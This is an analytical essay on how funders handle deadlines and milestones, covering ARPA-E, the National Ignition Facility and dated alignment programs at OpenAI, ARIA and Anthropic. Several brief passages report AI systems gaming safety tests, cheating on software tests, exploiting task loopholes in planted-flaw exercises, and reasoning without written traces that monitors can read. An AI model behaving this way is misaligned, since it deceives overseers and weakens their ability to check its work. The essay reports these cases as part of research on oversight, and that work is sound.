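A longer grant may do little on its own. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered academic researchers hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and length and asked how each would change their research. Longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among tenured professors, and only slightly. This fits Manso's emphasis on job security, because researchers without a permanent post still have to find their next job when the grant ends. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design has more effect on who applies than on what the winners do. The survey weakens the case for expecting large gains from grant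 length alone, though people may behave differently with real money.

### The cost of a new topic

A funder's milestones often require scientists to change topic as well as deliver on time. A 2018 draft of Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* estimated that shifting a scientist's topic by one standard deviation, which Myers describes as a small change of direction, took four times the funding, or about $1 million more a year. Even so, the draft found that directed and undirected research had roughly similar costs and benefits at current levels of spending.

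Teams also tend to do less influential work on topics they know less well. Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, analyzed nearly a million biomedical papers from 2000 to 2008 and measured how much each team had already published on the paper's topic. Papers by teams one standard deviation above average in experience were more than twice as likely to be among the 5% most cited in their field as papers by teams one standard deviation below. Good teams might have more experience, so Alnor also compared papers by the same team in the same year. The odds of a highly cited paper were still about twice as high on the more familiar topic.

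Citations are an imperfect guide, because a team already known in its field will attract more of them. Alnor still takes the results as support for funding researchers who already work on the topic a funder cares about.

This seems to conflict with the Howard Hughes study, in which scientists moved further from their old topics and still published more highly cited papers. Earlier research that Alnor reviews may explain the difference. Biomedical scientists had more impact when they concentrated on a few topics within any three-year period, and also when they changed topics between periods. Changing direction can increase impact if scientists have time to become good at the new subject. A milestone due in the first year or two measures their progress when inexperience hinders them most.

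### Meeting the target without taking the risk

When a funder pays for a measured result, researchers look for the easiest way to produce it, which may not be what the funder had in mind. They can do this without fraud by promising something that is almost certain to work. They also have less time for useful work that nobody measures. In safety tests of AI systems, the system itself may also game the test.

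NIH reviewers expect applicants to plan experiments far ahead and to show preliminary results, and scientists who fail to deliver may lose their renewal. According to Azoulay and colleagues, this has led many scientists to submit research that is already quite developed. Such projects are likely to meet their aims, so a funder who looks only at the share of aims met would think the system was working well, even though the grants pay for less exploration than the applications suggest.

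Setting a target failure rate doesn't necessarily lead people to take more risks. Manso describes a Bank of America team that tried out new services in 25 branches. Its managers set a target failure rate of 30% to encourage risky experiments, but only 10% failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the rest of the bank would not accept a team with too many failures. Executives considered raising the target to 40%, but that would not have addressed this concern.

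### When a project should end

A funder who tolerates failure will also keep paying for some projects that should stop. Manso accepts this cost. Keeping a researcher on after a failure can be wasteful, and it makes sense only because the promise to do so encouraged the researcher to take the risk. Venture capital firms have a similar problem. Their partners share in the profits but bear little of the losses, so they have a reason to keep weak companies going too long.

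In their 2018 study of DARPA and its imitators, Azoulay and colleagues argue that the funder can do the exploring itself, through a program director who accepts that many projects will fail and ends the weak ones. About half of the projects that ARPA-E funded between 2009 and 2015 had review scores too low to win under a strict ranking. The researchers report every quarter, so the director has a good idea of what they are trying. That weakens Manso's assumption that the funder sees only success or failure. Manso also found that funders should rely less on paying for results as they get better information about the work itself.

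Some evidence suggests that paying for milestones works. ARPA-E's projects produced patents more often than similar projects funded by the rest of the Energy Department, and publications at least as often. But ARPA-E may have chosen more promising projects, and Azoulay and colleagues concede that solid evaluations of the DARPA approach are still hard to find.

A funder can keep paying a researcher whose project has failed without continuing the project. In the worked example, a new method that fails in the first year has only a 13% chance of working in the second, so the researcher should abandon it. But the funder should still pay for the second year, because without that promise the researcher would have chosen the known method. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute does something similar by funding the scientist, who can drop a failing project without losing the appointment. In the lemonade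 experiment, paying players whose game ended early offset more than half of the loss caused by the threat of early termination.

Payment by results works best when people already know how to do the job and the main risk is that they will do it slowly or badly, as with making vaccine doses or sequencing DNA to a set standard. Go/no-go milestones can also suit a young technology if its performance is easy to measure and the known method can't meet them. Azoulay and colleagues think DARPA's approach works best on existing technologies that few people have explored.

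Tolerating failure is better when researchers still have to find out which questions to ask, and when useful results may take five years or more. It is also expensive, because the funder pays for more dead ends and has to judge people well. The Howard Hughes evidence comes from scientists who were already exceptional, and Azoulay and colleagues say it is unclear how easily, or at what cost, anyone could extend the program to many more scientists.

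## What have funders done when a program fell behind?

A funder whose program is running late can extend the deadline, restate the goal, redirect the work toward another approach, shrink the program, or stop it. US officials gave the search for an HIV vaccine three more years, and the Human Brain Project changed its leaders and its priorities. Most funders combine several of these options.

ARPA-E, the American energy research agency, decides every quarter what to do about any of its hundreds of small projects that have fallen behind. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a much larger project, is a $3.5 billion laser in California that missed its main milestone in 2012 and met it ten years later.

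### Red, yellow and green

Congress requires ARPA-E's program directors to recommend restructuring or ending projects as needed, and the agency sets no fixed limit on missed milestones. The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, part of a 2017 assessment, describes how the directors used this freedom in the agency's first six years.

Before work starts, the team and the program director agree on a budget, a length and a set of technical milestones. The average award is $2.3 million, and projects are initially planned to last from six months to four years. The team then reports every quarter, and the director rates the project's technical progress, costs, schedule and overall status. Green means the project is on track, yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover, and red means it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover.

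When a team misses a milestone, the director tries to find out why. If the target was too ambitious, the director and the team may lower, postpone or drop it. If a team meets its milestones easily, the director may make the later ones harder or bring them forward.

Directors rated 55% of quarters green, 38% yellow and 7% red, but 39% of projects had at least one red quarter and only 9% stayed green throughout. Just 25 of 440 projects (6%) ended early, and 22 of those were red at the end, so roughly seven in eight of the projects that ever turned red ran to their full term. The National Academies describe all 440 as completed but elsewhere count only 234 that had finished by the end of 2015. If the 440 included projects still running, the final share that ended early would be higher than 6%, and perhaps nearer 11%.

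Directors usually gave a struggling project more time. On average, they extended projects by half a year and raised budgets by $0.2 million. They also added or removed a milestone in at least 45% of projects. The share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the agency's database doesn't separately record changes to a milestone's target or due date.

### What happens to a red project

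The National Academies also calculated how often a project moved from one rating to another between quarters.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

These rates give a rough forecast for a project that has just turned red, if they hold and the next rating depends only on the current one. There are three ways for the project to be red two quarters later. It can stay red both times, turn yellow and fall back, or turn green and fall back. Adding the three gives

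(0.66 × 0.66) + (0.29 × 0.08) + (0.05 × 0.01) = 0.46.

Repeating the calculation for each rating and each quarter gives this forecast.

| Quarters later | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| 2 | 46% | 41% | 13% |
| 3 | 34% | 45% | 21% |
| 4 | 26% | 46% | 28% |

A project rated red has about a 74% chance of being out of the red a year later, and only a 19% chance of staying red for all four quarters. A rule that ended projects at the first red rating would therefore end many that would have recovered. But a red rating is still a bad sign, because a project that starts the year green has a 53% chance of ending it green, almost twice the chance of one that starts red.

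The forecast is probably too hopeful. Ended projects drop out of the data, so the red projects that remain are the ones directors thought worth continuing. The director who rates a project also helps set its milestones, and a project can turn green because the director dropped a target the team could not reach. The calculation also ignores each project's history, although a project in its third red quarter is probably in worse shape than one in its first.

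If projects kept changing ratings at these rates indefinitely, about 12% would be red at any time, and the rest would be split almost evenly between yellow and green. But 7% of quarters were red and 55% were green. Projects may start out green and finish before the ratings settle, and the loss of ended projects would shift the figures the same way. In either case, the rates are a poor guide to what happens over many years.

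### Does active management improve the results?

Goldstein and Kearney, who analyzed the ARPA-E data as consultants for the National Academies, later studied the effects of such changes. *Know when to fold 'em* (2020) treats each project as a set of options the agency holds to abandon, cut or expand it as results come in. They found that staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance.

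When staff cut a project's time or money, it was less likely to produce short-term results than a project that ended up about the same size without a cut. Directors may have correctly picked out the weak projects, or the cuts themselves may have done damage, since a team that planned for three years and gets two may have to stop halfway through an experiment. The cuts weren't made at random, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

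Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make public research more productive if the funder also takes large risks when choosing projects. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that directors notice trouble and act on it. It does not establish whether the whole portfolio did better than it would have under a hands-off funder, and short-term outputs such as patents and publications are a weak measure of an agency meant to transform energy technology.

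New directors don't seem more likely to end their predecessors' projects early. Directors usually serve three years, and 70% of projects changed director at least once, but the National Academies found no relationship between a change of director and early termination.

ARPA-E can end projects fairly easily because they are small. If a director ends one battery project, the agency still has others, and no laboratory closes. NIF's sponsor also paid for two other large fusion facilities, but the sponsor's target date for ignition depended on NIF alone.

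### NIF's 2012 deadline

NIF focuses 192 laser beams on the inside of a small gold cylinder. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which blast away the surface of a peppercorn-sized capsule of hydrogen fuel. The rest of the capsule collapses and squeezes the fuel until atomic nuclei fuse. Fusion releases helium nuclei (alpha particles), and if they heat the surrounding fuel enough, the reaction spreads. The program defined ignition as fusion releasing at least as much energy as the laser delivers.

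The United States last tested a nuclear weapon underground in 1992. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after the country's warheads, wanted ignition to study weapon-like conditions in a laboratory. In 2005 it set up the National Ignition Campaign to manage the work. That year JASON, a group of outside scientists who advise the government, judged ignition unlikely by the end of fiscal year 2010.

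GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (April 2010) repeated the warning. Independent experts told the auditors that the first ignition attempt, due late that year, would probably fail. The campaign's cost had risen from $1.6 billion to over $2 billion, and its end date had slipped by a year to September 2012. Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory that runs NIF, had taken four years to set up the standing committee of outside experts that reviewers had recommended. The committee reported to the laboratory's director and mostly reviewed work that was already done.

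GAO also found that NNSA had moved some tasks needed for ignition, such as installing concrete doors to block radiation, from the construction project to the campaign. Construction therefore finished in March 2009 with important work still to do. According to the *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*, the facility then lacked almost all the instruments and infrastructure for ignition experiments, and installing them took about half of the next three years.

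The campaign had seven key milestones, which Quintenz (2012), in *Inertial Fusion in NNSA*, listed for a fusion conference two months after it ended.

| Milestone | Due by the end of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a readiness review for high-energy shots | March 2011 | Completed |
| Approve the first set of measuring instruments | March 2011 | Completed |
| Begin full ignition experiments | September 2011 | Completed |
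| Run the first experiments to tune the fuel's compression | September 2011 | Completed |
| Operate the laser at 1.8 megajoules | March 2012 | Completed |
| Show limited alpha heating | June 2012 | Missed |
| Release as much fusion energy as the laser delivers | September 2012 | Missed |

The campaign completed every milestone that depended on building equipment or starting an experiment, but missed the two that depended on how the fuel behaved. A sponsor who counted milestones in the spring of 2012 would have found that the campaign had met all five so far, with no sign that the goal was out of reach. The order of the work explains part of this, since nobody can test for alpha heating before the laser works. But the plan included no earlier test of whether the physics was going as expected, even though the campaign was taking measurements that could have provided one.

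### The models were wrong

One such measurement was a score that combined the fusion energy from a shot with how tightly the fuel was squeezed. A score of 1 meant a yield of one megajoule, and significant alpha heating would appear at about 0.3 to 0.5. In the summer of 2012 the score was 0.1, according to the Department of Energy's *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012).

Ten outside experts took part in that review, four months before the deadline. The officials in charge asked each of them for the probability of ignition by the end of December, but the officials' summary gives only the phrases "extremely low" and "highly unlikely". Several reviewers were optimistic about ignition within a few years. Numbers would have been more useful to the sponsor, because "highly unlikely" could mean 1% or 15%, which might justify different decisions.

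The reviewers were most worried about the computer simulations, which had predicted that the existing designs would ignite or at least show strong alpha heating. To match the measurements, the scientists had to adjust the X-ray energy in their models by up to 60%, though better data on the capsule's material had recently reduced this to about 20%. The capsule's shell also began to mix into the fuel, which spoils the reaction, when the implosion went faster than 300 kilometers a second, and the design needed 370.

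The errors in the models mattered so much because the team could make few attempts. By December 2012 NIF had carried out only about 37 implosions with frozen fuel, far too few to find a working design by trial and error. The scientists were supposed to use the simulations to choose each next experiment. In *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (Physics Today, 2012), an NNSA official said the whole schedule had been based on the assumption that the models would be a good guide.

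The laser worked better than its design required. The reviewers accepted the team's plan to use thicker capsules and more laser power for the rest of the year. If that did not bring substantial progress, they wanted the program to shift to finding out why the models had failed.

### From "when" to "if"

The campaign ended on September 30, 2012, about a factor of ten short of its goal. NNSA mostly followed the reviewers' advice. It cut the share of laser time for ignition from about 80% to 40% and gave the rest to weapons research and basic science. The ignition budget fell from $110 million in 2012 to a requested $84 million in 2013. Congress had required a report on the obstacles to ignition and on what would happen if the money went to extending the life of existing warheads instead.

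*Report defines new path for NIF* (2012) describes NNSA's new plan, which set aside three years to understand the physics before another assessment in 2015. The deadline was now for deciding whether ignition was possible with NIF's methods. Without evidence of progress by then, funding would probably end, according to Physics Today's *US government sets plan for National Ignition Facility* (2012). Leaders of the laboratories and companies that carried out the program drew up the plan, and NNSA added an overview. These leaders knew the problems best, but they also had the most to lose if the program stopped.

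The scientists stopped aiming directly at ignition and investigated why the capsules collapsed unevenly. One cause was the thin membrane that held the capsule in place, which exploded when X-rays hit it. Another was the tiny glass tube that filled the capsule with fuel. The team also put more of the laser's energy into the start of each pulse, which made the implosion more stable but limited how far the fuel could be compressed. In 2014 these "high-foot" shots released more fusion energy than the fuel had absorbed (Harris, 2017, *The long road to ignition*). That was a much lower bar than ignition, because most of the laser's energy never reaches the fuel. By 2016 the program had demonstrated alpha heating in a laboratory for the first time, the milestone it had missed in June 2012.

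Twenty outside experts took part in the promised assessment, which NNSA published in May 2016. They blamed the campaign's failure partly on managers who had worked around problems without understanding them. They also concluded that the question was now "if" NIF could reach ignition in its existing form, "and not when". NNSA's new goal for 2020 was to determine whether NIF could ignite and, if that was improbable, to explain why.

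NNSA had planned to settle nearly the same question by 2015. That deadline passed without an answer, and the agency gave itself five more years. Stephen Dean, the president of a fusion advocacy group, told the American Institute of Physics that officials "don't want to be held to ignition" (*National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits*, 2016). In his view, they had shifted the case for NIF from energy to weapons.

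Dean's complaint is only partly fair. In 2012 an official said that ignition "was never the endgame," and that was true of NIF's mission. GAO had described weapons research as NIF's primary mission in 2010, and NNSA had always had other uses for the laser. But the statement is unconvincing as a description of the campaign, because NNSA had put ignition in its name and made it the final milestone, and in 2009 NIF's supporters had come close to promising it.

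David Crandall, who had helped oversee NIF for NNSA, told AIP that the failure made weapons scientists much more careful about extending their models beyond the data from past nuclear tests.

### Ignition, ten years late

Herrmann, NIF's director, told Congress that the facility's fusion yield had doubled by the halfway point of the new plan. But NNSA's internal review at its 2020 deadline concluded that ignition was "likely beyond current experimental capabilities", according to AIP. This was NNSA's first fairly clear answer on whether NIF could reach ignition. The agency proposed to cut the whole laser-fusion program by $46 million, to $529 million, and to turn NIF more firmly toward weapons work.

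On August 8, 2021, an experiment at NIF released 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy, eight times the previous record, from 1.9 megajoules of laser energy. Four months later nobody had repeated it. *Record Setting NIF Experiment Has NNSA Rethinking Pivot From Fusion* (ExchangeMonitor, 2021) quotes an NNSA official as saying that the result had changed the agency's thinking "a little bit", although the agency still doubted that the laser as built could reach ignition. Congress rejected a proposed cut, as it had two years earlier, and gave the program $580 million for 2022.

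On December 5, 2022, NIF released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy, as ExchangeMonitor's *NIF achieved fusion ignition at Livermore, lab says* (2022) reported. That met the campaign's definition of ignition ten years and two months after the deadline. Charging the lasers takes far more energy than the shot releases, so NIF remains a long way from being a power source.

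NIF has repeated ignition many times, and in April 2025 it released 8.6 megajoules, just over four times the laser energy, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). The laboratory credits better targets and better control of the laser. In October 2025 scientists used an ignition-class shot to expose samples of weapons-grade plutonium to intense neutron radiation, the kind of experiment NNSA had wanted NIF for. Operators have since had to limit the laser's energy temporarily because of wear and debris, but the laboratory plans an upgrade that could raise yields above 30 megajoules.

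### Comparing the options

The two agencies used the five options very differently.

| Option | ARPA-E | NIF |
|---|---|---|
| Extend | Half a year per project on average | One year before the campaign ended, then no new date for ignition |
| Restate the goal | Milestones added or removed in at least 45% of projects | From reaching ignition by 2012 to judging whether it was possible, by 2015 and then by 2020 |
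| Redirect | New milestones as results came in | From attempting ignition to studying why implosions fell short |
| Shrink | Time or money cut for some projects | Ignition's share of laser time cut from about 80% to 40% |
| Stop | 25 of 440 projects | Never, though NNSA proposed to curtail ignition work in 2021 |

Extending a deadline works best when the team knows what remains to be done and needs time to do it, which was true of some of ARPA-E's late projects. NIF's extra year, by contrast, helped show that the models were wrong, but the campaign ended before the scientists could correct them.

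In 2012, NNSA changed its goal to answering the question "Can NIF ignite?" Restating a goal has a bad reputation, often for good reason, but this was more honest than promising another date for ignition, which nobody could have defended. However, the new question had no test, so a program that kept making some progress could answer "we still don't know" for a long time. NNSA's threat to end funding had the same flaw, because it applied only if there was no evidence of progress, and there was plenty of such evidence by 2015.

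Redirecting the work helped NIF more than any other choice, as far as anyone can tell from one case. The campaign had been trying to reach the goal with models that did not describe the implosions, and the redirection let the scientists use the laser to correct those models. The reviewers recommended the change before the deadline passed. By the same reasoning, the warnings from JASON and GAO were a reason to do some of this work earlier. ARIA, a British research agency, has also changed the plan of an AI safety program partway through.

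A funder can shrink a program and still pursue its goal while learning more, provided that enough money remains for the key experiments. NIF could shrink its ignition work cheaply because weapons scientists were waiting to use the laser. This would have been harder for an agency with a single-purpose facility, since an idle machine still needs maintenance and staff.

Funders can stop a project most easily when it is small and they can spend the money elsewhere. ARPA-E's directors still ended few projects. They may have judged well which projects could recover, or they may have disliked delivering bad news. We can't tell which from the projects they ended, because nobody knows what those projects would have achieved.

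### Was NNSA right to persist?

NIF achieved ignition in 2022, proving that it could do what its builders had promised. Stephen Bodner, a former head of laser fusion at the US Naval Research Laboratory, had predicted in 1995 that instabilities would prevent ignition, and in 2016 he said that a new review had vindicated him. The 2022 result showed that Bodner was wrong and that NNSA's own 2020 review was too pessimistic.

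None of this shows that continuing was the right decision at the time. A funder in 2012 had to weigh the chance of success against the cost of going on, which depends on which spending is included. If the ignition budget had stayed at $84 million a year, ten years would have cost about $0.8 billion. The whole laser-fusion program, which also paid for NIF's operation and two other large facilities, cost roughly $500 million a year, or about $5 billion over the decade. If the chance of ignition within ten years was 20%, ignition had to be worth more than about $4 billion to justify continuing on the first figure, or more than $25 billion on the second.

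The lower figure better reflects the real choice, because NNSA would have run the laser for weapons research anyway. It is still too low, since ignition experiments used laser time that other scientists wanted. For a program without a second use, the higher figure would be the better one to use, and the case for persisting would be much weaker.

The experts' forecasts are another reason for caution, because outside experts could have told NNSA that it would miss its date but not whether to give up. Outsiders were right about the near-term deadlines in 2005, 2010 and 2012, but longer-term predictions were poor in both directions. Several reviewers in 2012 expected ignition within a few years, and it took ten. In 2020, NNSA's reviewers thought ignition was probably out of reach, and it came two years later.

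The 2022 result is also a single case, with the same survivorship bias as Apollo. A few years after a missed deadline, a program that will eventually succeed can look like one that never will, since both may have better instruments, improving results and a new plan. Some programs that miss their main goal quietly change their description, which makes them easy to overlook. Dean gave an example in 2016. In 1980 the Energy Department's other fusion effort, which confines the fuel with magnets, was presented as an energy program that would build a working power plant by 2000. By 2016 the department classified it as a science program, and it had no such plant.

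## What happened when alignment research was given dates?

Three well-known alignment efforts had target or end dates in 2027, and all three had changed course by the end of 2026. OpenAI gave a team four years to solve a central alignment problem but disbanded the team after ten months. ARIA, the British research agency, cancelled the machine-learning part of a safety program that ends in 2027. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models by 2027, but its interpretability researchers have since moved away from the long-term work they had expected would achieve this.

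### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team formed to find a way to control superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), argued that the team was needed because methods such as RLHF depend on people judging what a system produces, and people will not be able to judge the work of a system much smarter than they are.

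The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to have such systems do most of the remaining work. It first needed a training method for tasks that people find hard to grade, which would rely partly on AI systems helping to evaluate other AI systems. It would then check the resulting model by searching automatically for bad behavior and for warning signs in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

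In a footnote, OpenAI defined success as a solution with evidence and arguments that convinced researchers in machine learning and safety. This is a more honest test than most moonshots have had, because the company could not decide by itself that it had succeeded. But the test applied only at the end. OpenAI set no date for the automated researcher or for any step toward it, so until July 2027 outsiders could check only whether the team got the resources it was promised.

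### The promised computing power

OpenAI had promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, mostly specialized chips, and is the main expense in this kind of research. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that share. It got a much smaller allocation from the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget meetings.

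One of these people said the company never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, a team with almost no chips in its third year would still have been on schedule.

Another weakness was that "secured to date" limited the pledge to a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total computing power doubled every year, a team that always had 20% of the 2023 amount would have 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. The company could have kept its promise while spending a shrinking share of its resources on a problem it had called critical.

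Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board, including Sutskever, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

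Sutskever left in May 2024. Leike resigned two days later and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other jobs in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach based on rigorous testing and close feedback, which Kahn read as a turn away from theoretical work on future systems.

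In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### Did the date fail, or the commitment?

Superalignment ended before anyone could find out whether four years was enough. The team existed for about a fifth of that time and, if Kahn's sources are right, never had the resources that the plan assumed, so researchers learned very little about how hard the problem is. When NIF missed its 2012 deadline, the sponsor at least learned that the computer models were wrong, because it had paid for the experiments.

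OpenAI's choice of a single deadline four years away may still have contributed, because a team with no earlier deadline has little to show when it competes for chips every quarter against teams with a product to release. Earlier milestones would have given the team results to point to, or exposed a lack of progress that justified the cuts. Its budget seems to have depended on Sutskever's influence. Kahn's sources said he was the only member with enough standing in the company to argue for it successfully.

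The company made the promise, controlled the chips and decided what the promise meant. In Manso's model of innovation, researchers take risks only if they trust the funder to keep paying. This suggests that such control matters, because a promise of long-term support gives researchers little protection if the funder can quietly reinterpret it.

OpenAI's leaders may sincerely have concluded that testing current models was a better use of chips than preparing for superintelligence, and that would be a defensible change of method. But a sponsor making such a change can announce it before cutting the resources and tell the public what will happen to the original goal.

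The automated researcher returned as a dated goal in October 2025, when Altman said OpenAI wanted an AI system working as a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might fail completely. The first date has now passed, but it is hard for outsiders to judge whether OpenAI met the goal because Altman's announcement included no test of what would count as an intern. The purpose had also changed since 2023, when the automated researcher was a step toward alignment and half the work was proving that people could trust it. The new goals concern what the system can do.

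### ARIA's original plan

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives its program directors wide freedom, much as DARPA does. David Dalrymple, a software engineer and the first director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, designed it around a different way to supervise powerful systems. People would check a mathematical proof about what an AI system had produced, so they would not have to trust the system itself.

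Engineers working on a power grid, for example, would write a mathematical model of how the grid behaves and a specification of what counts as safe, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. An AI system would then design a controller and a proof that it meets the specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof, and operators would use the controller only if the proof passed. Finding such a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one takes little computation, so the AI can do the difficult part without anyone having to trust it. ARIA called the arrangement a "gatekeeper".

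In the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the original thesis, from early 2024, had two aims. The first was to show that advanced AI could be economically useful under mathematical guarantees, and the second was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. The second aim was political, and ARIA could not achieve it by funding research alone.

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas: mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications, including energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. For machine learning, it planned to give £18 million to one nonprofit with strong governance and security. It first funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, according to the funding page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

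### The pivot of November 2025

ARIA cancelled the £18 million competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. At the doubling time METR now estimates, the length of tasks the best models can complete grew roughly thirtyfold between the original thesis and the cancellation.

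The competition was meant to fund AI systems specialized in using the program's tools. Dalrymple now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the needed abilities soon without ARIA's help, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. After Dalrymple mentioned this to two colleagues, one of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

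Although Dalrymple had unusual freedom as a director, he admitted that until then he had not thought it possible to withdraw a published competition so late. Teams had spent months on proposals that no longer had a purpose, but that loss was small next to £18 million, almost a third of the program's £59 million budget.

ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools, which were originally meant for proofs about the control of physical systems. It widened their scope to include software, computer hardware and groups of interacting AI agents, and would release them free for anyone to use. Dalrymple thought AI companies would want to train their models with them. A model can pass a set of software tests by cheating, but cheating is much harder when the model must give a proof covering every possible case and a program checks that proof.

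Dalrymple called this a win for both sides, since models that are better at writing proofs would make the tools more valuable. It is also a spillover into capabilities, like the one critics of RLHF complain about. The case for accepting it is stronger here, because a model trained this way gets better at producing work that people can check. But skill at formal reasoning has many other uses, which ARIA does not control.

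### ARIA's two reasons

After the November decision, ARIA also reviewed the applications. It dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems such as energy grids, let the existing projects finish, and made cybersecurity the main focus. The program page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that progress in AI had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use systems can do serious harm as well as good.

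The hypothesis mattered because the applications were supposed to demonstrate a safer alternative to offering powerful models through an ordinary chat service. If companies were going to release such models openly anyway, a demonstration would do less to reduce the risk. Attackers would also soon have better tools, so defending critical software became more urgent. The funder was unusually plain in saying that a premise of its program had turned out to be false.

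Nora Ammann, who had worked on the program since before its launch, took over as director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. Ammann says the new thesis, published in May 2026, differs from the old one because AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected and timely international consensus on the gatekeeper approach had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI and no longer counts on governments agreeing how to deploy it.

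Faster progress in AI can explain the change without any failure by ARIA. Dropping the political goal is more of a retreat. Of the two original aims, it was the one that would have limited the risk from AI systems outside the program, and better tools don't replace it. Still, dropping it was more useful than keeping it on paper and funding demonstrations for governments that were not going to act on them.

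The program is still due to end in 2027. Success, in Ammann's narrow sense, would mean convincing demonstrations on systems that matter, and the tools to make them possible. The model for this is an earlier DARPA program called HACMS, in which software with mathematical proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Such proofs used to require far too much labor for large systems. Ammann expects AI to change that, and cites a test called MirrorCode, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program without help, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. But that example involves writing code, which is a different task from proving code correct.

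ARIA also now accepts applications continually and reviews them every quarter, instead of making a single £18 million award. Teams build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, and a separate group tries to break each system. If general-purpose models improve sharply halfway through a year, the next batch of projects can be more ambitious.

The remaining uncertainty is about alignment itself. The method is meant to let people rely on a firewall that has been proved to work without knowing whether the AI system that wrote it has good intentions. But people, often with an AI's help, must still write the specification, and a proof of the wrong specification is worthless. Ammann accepts that how much AI can help the program depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are. She lists as an open question whether to assume that leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

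### Anthropic's 2027 goal

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei announced Anthropic's goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

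The two targets differ, since detecting most problems is easier than fully diagnosing a very advanced system. But 2027 looks more like the year by which Anthropic would need the method than the year its own experts expected to have it. The 2025 date for Alzheimer's treatments had the same weakness.

Anthropic's researchers already had some results. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, they had found over 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so they had found perhaps 3% of the total. They had also traced a few "circuits", the chains of features that carry out a step of reasoning, such as working out that Dallas is in Texas before naming the state capital. They found these circuits mostly by hand and expected a model to contain millions.

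Anthropic had tried one exercise that resembled a test of the goal. One group deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other groups tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. To turn this into a milestone, Anthropic would have had to say how many planted flaws the tools must find, in which models, and how often they could raise a false alarm, but the essay gives no such numbers.

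### Why the interpretability team changed direction

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team explained why it had turned to work that should help within 18 months. Part of the reason, according to Lindsey, is that a complete account of how models work has proved difficult to get, while translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language is going better.

The other reasons come from the models. Safety researchers often catch bad behavior by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Interpretability may then be the only way to see some of the unwritten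 thinking. The team has also had to investigate real incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, which takes time from long-term research.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of tool the team now favors. It uses two copies of the model being studied. The first turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, into a written description. The second rebuilds the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the two together until the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description must carry real information about what was going on inside the model.

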